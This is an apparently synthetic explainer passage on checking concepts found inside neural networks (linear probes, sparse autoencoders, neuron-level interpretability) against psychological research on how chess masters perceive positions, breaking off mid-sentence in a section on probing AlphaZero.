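# Using research on human expertise to validate concepts found inside AI models

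## What does it mean to check a model's concepts against human expertise?

Neural networks learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, and nobody writes down what any of them stands for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Researchers often find a pattern inside a network and give it a human name, such as "king safety" in a network that plays chess or "pleural effusion" (fluid around a lung) in one that reads chest X-rays. Psychologists have spent decades studying how chess masters and radiologists perceive a position or a scan. Their findings come from outside the network, so they might serve as a check on the names.

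In a typical chess study, a researcher might collect a few thousand positions, sort them by whether White's king is safe or exposed, find a direction inside a chess network that separates the two groups, and label it "king safety". Accuracy on new positions is some evidence that the label is right, but safe kings have usually castled, so a direction that tracked only castling might score nearly as well. Even if the direction does track safety, the network might not use it when choosing a move. And a network that does use it might still sort positions in a way no chess master would recognise.

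Wrong names for the patterns found inside models have begun to matter in practice. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift in the work of the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, from trying to decompose networks completely to monitoring models for misbehaviour and tracing its causes. An investigator who trusts a mislabelled pattern may blame the wrong cause for a model's misbehaviour.

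### Layers, activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. The list a layer produces for one input is called the activation. Just as two numbers can mark a point on a map, a list of 512 numbers marks a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular mix of the 512 numbers, with a set amount of each.

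A linear probe learns such a recipe from labelled examples. Suppose the activation has only three numbers. Position A, with a safe king, gives (2.0, 0.5, 1.0), and position B, with an exposed one, gives (0.5, 1.5, 1.0). Training on many labelled positions yields the weights (0.8, −1.0, 0.3) and a constant of −0.5. The probe multiplies, adds and gets a score:

- A: 0.8 × 2.0 − 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.9
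- B: 0.8 × 0.5 − 1.0 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.5 = −1.3

The logistic function, which maps any score to a value between 0 and 1, converts these scores into probabilities of 71% and 21% that the king is safe. The three weights are the "king safety direction". If the probe does well on positions that were not in its training data, king safety is decodable from that layer.

A probe finds only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the other end. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation **x** as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

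**x** ≈ f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + **b**

Each **d** is a direction, each f measures how strongly that feature is active, and **b** is a constant. Training penalises the gap between the sum and the true activation and pushes most of the f's to zero. It uses no labels, so a person or a language model names each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it and guessing what they have in common.

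The guess can go wrong because the method failed to separate two features before anyone tried to interpret them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that learns only by reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. An SAE trained on chess games in which kings were safe exactly when they had castled would have no way to tell safety from castling.

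### The missing answer key

Nobody knows which features a language model has, so researchers can't test an SAE directly by comparing its features with the model's own. Instead, they use indirect measures, such as how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activations or how well a written label predicts when a feature will fire.

Board games offered a way around this problem. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games, given only as lists of moves, yet it produced a legal move 99.8% of the time. That suggests it tracks where the pieces are. A short program can compute their exact positions from any transcript, so concepts found inside the model could be checked against the actual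 board.

For chess, the key had 768 yes-or-no entries, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. Karvonen and colleagues then scored each SAE in two ways. Coverage is the average, across all entries, of the best F1 score that any single feature achieves. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector catches most true cases with few false alarms. Reconstruction measures how well the features together can rebuild the board, using only features that correctly indicate some piece on some square at least 95% of the time they are active.

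| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random network's near-zero reconstruction score is the most important result here, because it shows that the SAE was picking up something the trained network had learned. The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 also needs explaining, since few features matched one piece on one square, yet together the features recovered most of the board. This can happen if a feature responds to a common configuration of several pieces, and so reliably indicates each of them. Such a configuration seems similar to a chunk, the psychologists' term for a familiar group of pieces that an expert perceives as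 one unit, although the benchmark did not test for this resemblance.

The key is limited because it gives the state of the board, and a network could in principle store the board in some other format. Karvonen and colleagues also scored strategic properties such as pins, which they chose from their own knowledge of the game and from earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero. They conceded that their metrics depend on researchers' preconceptions. King safety is even harder to check, because the rules determine whether a knight is on f3 but not how safe a king is. A chess engine's hand-written formula could score king safety, but the score would reflect its programmer's opinion.

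Researchers then returned to language models, which have no board state to check features against. Karvonen and others built SAEBench, now the standard test suite, from indirect measures. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of these measures and concluded that researchers should stop using two. At some settings, both gave an SAE lower scores the longer it had trained, as if training made it worse. The most dependable measure checks features against 113 labelled datasets, so its correct answers come from people.

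Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built SAEs with key parts fixed at random values, or held close to them, and ran the usual tests on a real language model. These SAEs scored 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting labelled properties, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. If a mostly random SAE scores about as well as a trained one, the scores are weak evidence that the features are real.

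Other researchers have tested SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 features and found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of them, while still explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, used 16,384 artificial features with more realistic structure, including hierarchies and correlations. Their best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88 at detecting the features it had matched, compared with 0.974 for probes trained with labels. Nobody knows whether artificial data is easier or harder for SAEs than data from a real network. But the SAEs fell short in these tests even though the features were linear directions by construction, as SAEs assume.

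### Which unit should get the name?

As of late 2026, researchers also disagree about what they should be naming. The simplest candidate is the neuron, a single unit in one of the network's layers. Anthropic (2023) argued against it because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things; one in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The favoured explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular as a way to separate these overlapping features.

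In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a misreading, though he presented the argument as a working hypothesis. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in one open language model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. In the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model's specialised "expert" blocks raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons do mix unrelated things. Earlier that year, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had supported Cammarata's view by finding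 that neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their examples shows that a neuron's description can leave out what the neuron adds to the output. A neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in answer to two unrelated questions, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper. The neuron's automatic description, which is based on what activates it, does not mention John.

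Not everyone accepts the cleaner picture. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word) but a larger number of them, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. This result matters for how many neurons a researcher would have to read, but it doesn't test the 90% estimate. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position, expecting compression in the channel that carries information between layers but not in the neurons themselves.

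If Cammarata is right, one source of error goes away, because a neuron is part of the network itself, while an SAE feature is part of a second network fitted to it. The naming problem remains, because the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing", as Cammarata says, and that is a question about human concepts. Suppose a neuron in a chess network responds to both a castled king and a bishop on g2. A beginner would call those two things, but a stronger player might see one, because a bishop on g2 is often part of the castled king's shelter.

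### Four claims behind one label

"This direction is king safety" can mean at least four things, each bolder than the one before:

1. The information is present: one can read king safety off the activations.
2. The network uses it: what it has stored there affects which move it picks.
3. The network organises it as experts do: it treats as alike the positions that masters treat as alike.
4. The same mechanism produces it: the network gets to its verdict by the steps a master's mind goes through.

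A probe that works on new positions is enough to show that a concept is present in the model, provided the researcher rules out simpler explanations. The test set needs positions where castling and king safety don't coincide, such as a castled king whose pawns have gone or an uncastled king behind a blocked centre. It also helps to repeat the exercise on a network with random weights. But a probe can show only that the concept is present. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, that detecting information in a representation does not explain how the model uses it.

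Showing that a network uses a concept requires a causal test. The researcher predicts that pushing the activation towards "exposed king" will make the network switch to defensive moves, then tests this and checks that unrelated behaviour doesn't change. Success is weaker evidence for the concept's name than it seems. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on the strength of the push. A researcher who tried only one strength would have named the direction after one task and missed the other three. Hewitt built this direction by optimisation, so ordinary directions may have more consistent effects, but there is still a strong case for trying several strengths. The near-tie on editing in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues is a similar reason to compare any causal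 result with a random baseline.

Claims about how a network organises its concepts need to be tested against data from people. The researcher has to find out which positions chess masters consider similar, or which pieces they group together, and then check whether the network's activations show the same pattern. One common tool is representational similarity analysis, which correlates the distances between items in one system with the distances between the same items in another. The comparison should include beginners, because if the network resembles them as closely as it resembles masters, the match probably reflects something about chess positions in general and tells us little about expertise. A match also doesn't show that the network uses this organisation, since later layers could ignore how an earlier layer arranges positions.

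The claim that a model and a human expert use the same mechanism is by far the hardest to support. A schoolchild and a calculator get the same answer to 12 × 12 by different methods. To argue that the method is shared, a researcher would want to see the same intermediate steps, the same kinds of mistake and the same failures on unfamiliar material. There is already reason to doubt it, because much of human skill may be a way of coping with limits that a network does not have. A chess master sees sharply only near the centre of the gaze and can hold only a few things in mind at once, while a network that takes in the whole board in one pass has neither limit.

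### Experts' opinions and findings about experts

"Human expertise" can mean experts' own judgments or what experimenters have found by measuring experts at work, and the two are easy to confuse. As examples of judgments, a grandmaster can rate 500 positions for king safety, and a radiologist can mark which X-rays show an effusion. Experimenters can measure how much of a position a master can rebuild from memory after a brief look, or where a radiologist's eyes come to rest on a scan. Experts may not know these things about themselves. For example, a chess master may perceive a position in chunks without being aware of it.

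Researchers need expert opinions to test whether a concept is present in a model. These opinions define what the direction is supposed to track, and they are the only answer key where the rules of the game don't settle the matter. But relying on them can lead to a circular argument. If a researcher trains a probe on a grandmaster's ratings and then finds that it agrees with the same grandmaster on new positions, this shows only that the ratings can be decoded from the model. Ratings are also weak evidence of how the concept is organised, because two players can give a position the same score for quite different reasons.

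Experimental findings are better for testing claims about organisation, and they at least bear on mechanism. Nobody used them to fit the probe, so the network could fail to match them. But they seldom concern the concept the probe is named after. A memory experiment can show how masters group the pieces around a king, but not whether the king is safe. To test "king safety" as something masters perceive, a researcher would therefore need the ratings to establish what the name refers to, and the experiments to predict how a network would behave if it perceived positions as masters do.

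## How do chess experts perceive a position?

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. He found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead, but spent the time on better moves. He remarked that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

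Such a quick advantage suggests that masters see something in the position before they calculate much. De Groot investigated this with a memory test. Players saw a position from an unfamiliar master game for 2 to 15 seconds, then rebuilt it from memory on another board. According to *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), de Groot's grandmaster put 93% of the pieces on the right squares after looking for two to five seconds. The weakest player, who would count as a good club player, barely reached 50%.

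### How pauses reveal chunks

The grandmaster might just have had an unusually good memory. To find out, Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, gave the test to a master, a "class A" player (a strong club player, two levels below master) and a beginner, using both real positions and positions with the pieces on random squares. After five seconds with a real middle-game position of 24 to 26 pieces, the master put back about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player about 8 and the beginner about 4. On the random positions, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real ones, and the master had no advantage, so the master's better memory was limited to realistic chess positions.

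The master's score of sixteen pieces was well below those of de Groot's best players. Some of the positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained of not getting the "sense" of them. On nine quieter positions from a puzzle book, the master's score rose from 62% to 81%. The master recognised the actual game in four of the nine, but scored 83% on those and 79% on the others, so recognising the game made little difference.

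Chase and Simon explained the results by chunking. Short-term memory holds perhaps five items, and they saw no reason to think a master's holds more. But if each item can be a familiar group of four or five pieces, five items are enough for more than 20 pieces. A beginner, who knows no such groups, needs a separate item for almost every piece.

To show that the chunks in this explanation exist, Chase and Simon needed a way to tell where one ends and the next begins. They used a second task, in which players copied a position that stayed in view beside them, and assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. On the videotapes, pieces placed without another look at the original rarely came more than two seconds apart. After a fresh look, the average gap was 2.8 seconds for the master and 3.5 for the beginner. Players in the memory task couldn't look back at the original while placing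 pieces, so Chase and Simon treated any pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between two chunks.

Chase and Simon checked whether the pauses marked real boundaries between chunks. For each pair of pieces placed one after the other, they noted which of five relations held: one attacks the other, one defends the other, they stand on neighbouring squares, they have the same colour, or they are the same kind of piece. A white pawn on g2 and a white knight on f3 have three of these, since the pawn defends the knight, stands next to it and shares its colour. If the pauses mark real boundaries, pairs within a chunk should share more relations than pairs that straddle a boundary, and they did.

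The earlier study had only three players, and its method had a flaw. Players often picked up several pawns at once and set them down quickly, so the size of a chunk may have depended on how much a hand can hold. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, repeated the work with 26 players, who placed pieces one at a time with a computer mouse. After subtracting the time taken to move the mouse, they found that 79.5% of placements within a glance took less than two seconds, compared with 1.1% of those that followed a new look at the position. Pairs of pieces that shared every relation except attack appeared 19.5 times as often within a glance as across two glances. For pairs with no relation, the ratio was 1.5.

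Gobet and Simon also worked out which relations hold a chunk together. Within chunks, this formula gave the expected time in seconds between one piece and the next:

time = 1.754 − 0.287 × (same colour) − 0.266 × (same kind) − 0.180 × (neighbouring squares)

Each bracket is 1 if the relation holds and 0 if it doesn't. The predicted gap is 1.02 seconds between two white pawns side by side, and 1.75 seconds between two pieces with none of these relations. The formula leaves out attack and defence because they added nothing significant. Gobet and Simon suggest that this is because they are rare. In real positions, only 2.3% of all pairs attack each other and 10% defend each other, while 48% share a colour. Even so, the result counts somewhat against the view that chunks are units of chess meaning, because a person could notice colour, kind and closeness without knowing the rules.

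The two-second rule is also better for averages than for individual cases. Gobet and Simon compared it with a rule that ignored time and put two successive pieces in the same chunk if they shared at least two relations. The two rules agreed on 64% to 74% of placements, depending on the task. That is far better than chance, but it leaves more than a quarter of the placements in doubt. Gobet and Simon accept that the method has serious difficulties for dividing a particular position into exact chunks.

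Other evidence for chunks supports what the pauses suggest. In a study by Chi, players drew lines around the groups they saw in a diagram. When they later rebuilt the position, they took about 3 seconds to go from one group to another and about 1.5 seconds between pieces of the same group. Some of the groups overlapped, which no method based on pauses could have detected. Frey and Adesman showed people a position on a screen in stages. People remembered it better when each stage added a chunk than when it added a column of the board, and better even than when they saw the whole position for the same total time. This is stronger evidence than the pauses, because the experimenters changed the grouping and memory changed with it.

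When de Groot and Gobet asked masters to describe what they had seen, the masters talked about the opening or the main plans and almost never mentioned chunks, clusters of pieces that attack or defend one another. Masters may find these clusters too obvious to mention, or they may have no words for them.

### From chunks to templates

Chase and Simon turned the idea into a theory of expertise. In their theory, a master has a huge store of chunks in long-term memory and finds the right one through a branching series of tests, such as whether there is a pawn on g2 or a king on g1. Psychologists call this series a discrimination net, and each test is assumed to take about 10 milliseconds. Once a chunk has been identified, short-term memory only has to hold a pointer to it. Chunks are also linked to moves, which would explain why good moves occur to masters so quickly.

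The usual estimate of 50,000 chunks came from a computer simulation called MAPP. It recalled positions better than a class A player but worse than a master, and its makers extrapolated from this that an expert knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Nobody has directly counted the chunks a person knows, and published estimates now go as high as 1.8 million.

Chase and Simon's theory didn't easily explain three findings. First, if a player holds the position in short-term memory, a distracting task between seeing it and rebuilding it should erase most of it. In several experiments the distraction did little harm, so at least some of the position must have reached long-term memory. But in the theory a new chunk takes about eight seconds to learn, and the players had only five. Second, strong players also describe positions on a larger scale than four or five pieces, in terms of openings and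 plans, and the theory didn't connect these descriptions to the chunks. Third, the master in Chase and Simon's own data recalled more chunks than the other players as well as bigger ones, but a short-term memory of fixed size should have allowed only the bigger ones.

Gobet and Simon proposed that a chunk that comes up often in a player's games grows into a template, a larger structure with a fixed core and slots for the details that vary. Suppose a player has studied hundreds of positions from one opening, and White always has a king on g1, a rook on f1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. These five pieces form the core. White's dark-squared bishop may be on e3, g5 or d2, so the template has a slot for it. A template takes a long time to learn, but a player can fill its slots quickly. It also has links to plans and typical moves, which connect the patterns to the way players talk.

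A program called CHREST turns this into a procedure with exact timings. Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, describe how it handles a five-second look at a position:

1. A simulated eye lands on a square and takes in the pieces up to two squares away in each direction.
2. The program sorts what it sees through its discrimination net. If it recognises a chunk or a template, it puts a pointer in short-term memory, which has room for three.
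3. If it has found a template, it fills the slots with other pieces from the board, at 250 milliseconds each.
4. It can also add a detail to a chunk it already knows, which takes two seconds. It can't create a new one, because that takes longer than five seconds.

Filling slots makes the difference because each takes only 250 milliseconds. In five seconds, the program could fill 20 slots if it did nothing else, but it could not create even one new chunk. CHREST builds its net beforehand by scanning about 50,000 positions from master games. It gives a chunk a slot only if the chunk has at least five elements and more than three of the branches below it share the same square, kind of piece or smaller chunk. A typical template has about ten pieces, and a few have more than 20.

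Templates should make masters' largest chunks much bigger than the ones Chase and Simon reported in 1973, and Gobet and Simon's experiment found that they were. The largest chunk in a position averaged 16.8 pieces for their five masters, compared with a typical 5 for the 1973 master. The masters recalled at most one more chunk than the class A players, so chunk size accounted for nearly all of their advantage. Gobet and Simon attribute the low 1973 figure to the handling of real pieces and to the master being out of practice. A reviewer worried that placing pieces one at a time with a mouse, as players did in the newer experiment, might join small chunks into large ones. Gobet and Simon reply that this should have affected weaker players just as much. That is a reasonable defence of the difference between masters and other players, but it is less convincing for the 16.8 average, because the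 mouse could have inflated chunk sizes for everyone.

### Rival explanations

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought that Chase and Simon gave too much weight to patterns and too little to thinking ahead. He pointed out that most of the patterns in the 1973 data consist of pawns, and that pawn formations don't suggest many moves. A group of three or four pieces is also a poor guide to what to play. Recognising the position on the board can help only with the first move, whereas good players look several moves ahead. Holding's theory, SEEK, explains chess skill by search, evaluation and knowledge.

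Holding and Reynolds supported this with an experiment on random positions. Stronger players remembered the positions no better than weaker players but were better at finding good moves in them. Chess skill can therefore help players choose moves even when it doesn't help them remember the position.

Gobet and Simon answer that Chase and Simon never limited recognition to the position on the board. A player who imagines a move sees a new position, which can also contain familiar patterns. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, a reply to Holding, also argues that SEEK lacks mechanisms for some of what it describes, and that pattern recognition could supply them. This reply successfully defends the theory against Holding and Reynolds, but if the patterns that matter can appear several moves into a player's calculations, a memory test on the position on the board misses many of them.

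Holding also argued that 2,500 chunks would be enough if players stored the pieces' positions relative to each other rather than their exact squares, because the same chunk would then serve for both sides of the board. The evidence went against this: players remembered positions less well when experimenters mirrored them or shifted groups of pieces across the board. A castled king on the wrong side of the board is apparently less familiar, even though its relations to the pieces around it are unchanged.

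Ericsson and Kintsch's theory of long-term working memory is closer to template theory. They propose that experts learn to store new information directly in long-term memory, attached to cues that will bring it back, which explains why distraction does so little harm. People who memorise long lists do something similar when they imagine each item at a different spot along a familiar street. The main difference from template theory is that players learn a template in advance for one type of position, whereas Ericsson and Kintsch also allow players to build new associations on the spot. Gobet compared four theories against the experiments on chess memory and judged that template theory did best. But Gobet is one of its inventors, and templates and new associations are hard to tell apart after a single recall.

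Vicente and Wang's constraint attunement hypothesis instead describes what an expert can exploit in a position, without specifying how the mind does it. For example, if White is attacking on one side of the board, White's pieces are likely to be on certain files. A master who notices the attack can rule out many arrangements when rebuilding the position from memory. The more such constraints a position contains, the greater the expert's advantage can be, and with no constraints there should be no advantage.

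Random positions could decide between this hypothesis and template theory. Chase and Simon had found no benefit from skill on them, but Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reported a small one. According to template theory, a few familiar patterns turn up on a random board by chance, and a player who knows more patterns spots more of them. Vicente and Wang pointed instead to how the positions are made. Experimenters usually shuffle the pieces of a real position, so the board still has, say, one queen on each side, and masters may know better than others which pieces to expect. Vicente and Wang proposed choosing the pieces at random too, and predicted that the advantage would then vanish.

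Gobet and Waters ran this experiment with 36 players, from weak club players to grandmasters. The fully random boards could have three black knights or no white king. Each player saw every position for five seconds.

| Players | Real positions | Shuffled pieces | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 83.7% | 18.3% | 14.8% |
| Masters and experts | 61.3% | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| Class A and B | 55.1% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
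| Class C and D | 40.1% | 12.3% | 12.0% |

Stronger players remembered the fully random boards slightly better. A gap of 100 points on the British rating scale, about the distance from an average club player to a grandmaster, corresponded to an increase in recall of 5.2 percentage points, or 1.25 pieces, after controlling for age and general visual memory. CHREST had predicted 6.1 percentage points. Gobet and Waters found no sign that stronger players were trying harder, guessing more or handling the mouse better.

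That is weak evidence against Vicente and Wang's prediction that skill would give no advantage. Skill explained about a tenth of the variation between players, and the grandmasters scored slightly below the next most skilled group. Gobet and Waters acknowledge that masters might just identify individual pieces faster, which would produce a small advantage without any chunks. CHREST was also badly wrong about boards where only a third of the pieces were random. It predicted that grandmasters would recall 53%, but they recalled 28%. Vicente and Wang correctly predicted that skill would help less as the boards became more random.

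### Do people who can't play chess have chunks?

None of these studies had included people with no knowledge of chess. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, compared 25 rated players with 25 people who couldn't correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. They also identified chunks in a new way that didn't depend on timing. Each person saw and rebuilt the same position several times, and if they placed the same pieces consecutively on two attempts, those pieces counted as a chunk. For real positions, these chunks were much better than chunks identified from pauses at predicting how much a person would remember from another board.

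Successive pieces within a chunk shared an average of 2.81 relations for players and 2.66 for non-players, which was not a significant difference. So people with no chess knowledge also show the rich relations within chunks that Chase and Simon had taken as a sign of that knowledge, presumably because anyone will tend to remember a row of white pawns together. A difference appeared when Gong and colleagues counted only attack and defence relations, which averaged 0.47 for players and 0.23 for non-players.

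The largest chunk averaged 4.56 pieces for players and 2.60 for non-players in real positions, and among players its size had a correlation of 0.60 with rating. Attack and defence relations didn't rise significantly with rating, so they separate players from non-players better than strong players from weak ones. The sample had no masters and each person saw only two positions of each type, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

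The players also recalled more chunks than the non-players, 2.74 against 1.02, which doesn't fit the idea that only chunk size matters. The figure of 4.56 is far below the 16.8 that Gobet and Simon reported. Some of that gap must come from the weaker players and some from the method, but nobody has tested the same masters with both methods.

*Expertise-dependent mental representation in chess* (Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues, 2026) examined the concepts that players can name. The researchers showed 51 players 15 diagrams of basic tactics, such as forks (one piece attacks two others at once) and pins (a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it). For each diagram, players marked which of the other 14 contained the same idea, making 210 judgements each. The researchers then worked out which diagrams each group of players treated as belonging together.

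The experts' judgements fell into four clusters: forks, skewers, confinements and pins. Intermediate players produced almost the same clusters, but separated pawn forks from other forks. Novices grouped some forks together but mixed others with pins. The similarity index was 0.837 between experts and intermediates and 0.575 between experts and novices, with 0.683 as the threshold for similarity. Küchelmann and colleagues had expected experts and intermediates to differ, and suggest the tactics were too basic to separate them.

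These are textbook categories, and the instructions told players to look for the shared idea. The study therefore shows that players past the beginner stage know these categories and can apply them, but not whether they group positions this way when nobody asks them to. The same question had come up years earlier. Linhares and Brum found that skilled players were better at matching positions by abstract strategic similarity, and Bilalić and Gobet replied that the players had done so because the instructions asked for it.

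### What players' eyes show

If masters see in chunks, they should be able to take in more of the board at a glance. Reingold, Charness and colleagues tested this in *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players* (2001). Two versions of a position alternated on a screen every second, with a brief blank in between, and the player had to find the one piece that changed. An eye-tracker followed the player's gaze so that only the pieces inside a circle around it were visible, while the rest appeared as grey blobs. The circle grew or shrank between blocks of trials until the player was about as fast as with the whole board visible. Its final size was the player's visual span.

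The experts' visual span was much larger than that of intermediates or novices on positions from real games, but no larger on random ones. Reingold and colleagues made the random boards by swapping pieces among the occupied squares, so both kinds of board had the same pattern of full and empty squares. The task needs no chess knowledge, so the novices' smaller span wasn't due to misunderstanding it. There were only eight experts, but the size of the difference and the control with random boards make this one of the most convincing results in the field.

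A second experiment used a three-by-three board and asked players whether a king was in check. Experts took 0.86 seconds on average and novices 1.21. Experts answered without moving their eyes from the centre on 15.9% of trials, compared with 1.6% for novices. When experts did move their eyes, they looked at the space between pieces more often than novices did. Replacing the usual chess symbols with letters did not significantly change the experts' advantage in speed or accuracy. Reingold and colleagues had expected the advantage to shrink, because they thought practice would help less with letters.

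The same group also studied players choosing a move on a full board. In *The perceptual aspect of skilled performance in chess*, Charness, Reingold and colleagues found that experts made fewer fixations (the brief pauses of the eye between jumps) than intermediates and moved their eyes further each time. On the small board, experts had tended to make shorter eye movements than weaker players, so the length of an eye movement is a poor guide to expertise unless one also knows the task. How long each fixation lasted didn't differ with skill in either study. In *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing*, Reingold and Sheridan (2023) later recorded eye movements as experts and novices looked for double checks, where two pieces attack the king at once. They too attribute experts' efficiency to long practice with chess patterns.

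Familiar patterns can also lead experts astray. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave strong players problems with a well-known solution and a better, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares relevant to the solution they already had. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The mechanisms and boundary conditions of the Einstellung effect in chess*, studied this effect in both experts and novices. The effect is evidence that patterns influence the search for a move as well as memory, and Holding's main doubt was whether they influence search. It also shows that eye movements can contradict what experts sincerely report about their thinking.

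### From a fixation to a perception

Eye-trackers record where the eyes point, but inferring what a person perceived requires further assumptions. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the work of Reingold and colleagues. Interpreting a fixation between two pieces as a sign of chunking requires assuming that experts store groups of pieces as units, that recognising these units makes them good at chess, and that people look at the middle of a unit when they take it in. The last assumption is the most doubtful. A player might look at an empty square because a piece could move there, or because their eyes landed short of the piece they were moving towards.

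This rests on a more general idea, the eye–mind assumption, that people are thinking about whatever they are looking at. Hessels and colleagues point out that research in several fields has produced strong evidence against strict versions of it. In reading, the difficulty of one word can affect how long people look at the next. In one visual search experiment, people looked straight at their target, looked away and then came back to it on between 5% and 55% of trials. Their eyes had apparently left before they had finished processing it. Chase and Simon had similarly written in 1973 that eye movements show roughly where the sharpest part of vision is aimed, but not which pieces a player sees from the corner of the eye or what the player learns from them.

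The visual span experiment avoids most of these problems. Reingold and colleagues hid part of the board and measured whether performance suffered, so they didn't have to interpret where the players looked. If an expert slows down when pieces three squares away disappear, the expert was using information from those pieces. Causal tests on networks use the same reasoning, and hiding pieces is more persuasive than mapping fixations for the same reason that a causal test is more persuasive than a probe.

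### Which findings could serve as a yardstick?

A finding is useful for judging a network only if it distinguishes experts from other people and doesn't depend on one way of measuring. Experts' memory advantage for real positions clearly meets both conditions. It has held up with wooden pieces and with computers, in several countries, and for players at every level. It is equally well established that the advantage nearly disappears on random boards. Experts' wider visual span is nearly as well supported, though the evidence comes from a smaller group of players. The evidence also supports the claim that chunks get larger with skill, but it doesn't establish a specific number of pieces per chunk.

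The relations within chunks are much less useful than they seemed in 1973. A network that grouped pieces by colour, kind and closeness would match people who can't play chess almost as well as it matched masters. Only the extra attack and defence relations suggest chess knowledge, and so far they distinguish players from non-players but not masters from club players. Experts' small advantage on random boards is also weak evidence, because patterns are only one possible cause.

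Researchers still disagree about how masters store a position. Templates explain the speed of masters' memory and its resistance to distraction, and CHREST makes predictions precise enough to be proved wrong, which its rivals mostly don't. But the direct evidence for very large chunks comes mainly from five masters who placed pieces with a computer mouse, and the theory of long-term working memory explains many of the same results. Researchers also disagree about how many chunks a master knows and how much those chunks contribute to choosing a move. Gong and colleagues suggest asking players to choose a move first and then testing their memory, which could show whether the pieces they remember together are the ones that led them to the move.

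## Do chess networks encode the concepts players name?

Research on chess networks has mostly tested whether a probe can detect concepts that players already have words for, such as forks, outposts and king safety, in a network's activations. This is a simpler question than the one psychologists asked about chess masters, which was how they group the pieces. Probes can detect many of the named concepts, even in a network trained without human games. It is harder to say what a high score means, or what to conclude about a concept with a low one.

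### What probes found in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search that looks ahead. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied the network without the search. The network's training included no human games or labels for human concepts, so if it still represents king safety, that concept probably reflects something about chess itself.

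McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. The simplest functions return 1 or 0, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops. The more complicated ones came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with hand-written formulas for material, mobility, threats, king safety and other aspects of a position, along with a total score. The researchers added 116 functions for features such as pins, forks and pawn structure. A computer can evaluate all of these functions, so nobody had to label positions by hand. The positions came from 100,000 games in a database of human play. For each concept, the researchers trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on about 30,000 others.

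Each of the network's 20 layers has 16,384 activations, 256 for every square of the board. With so many numbers to choose from, a probe can easily fit accidents in its training data, so McGrath and colleagues made it pay for the weights it used. For a concept with value c and an activation **z**, the probe looks for weights **w** and a constant b that minimise

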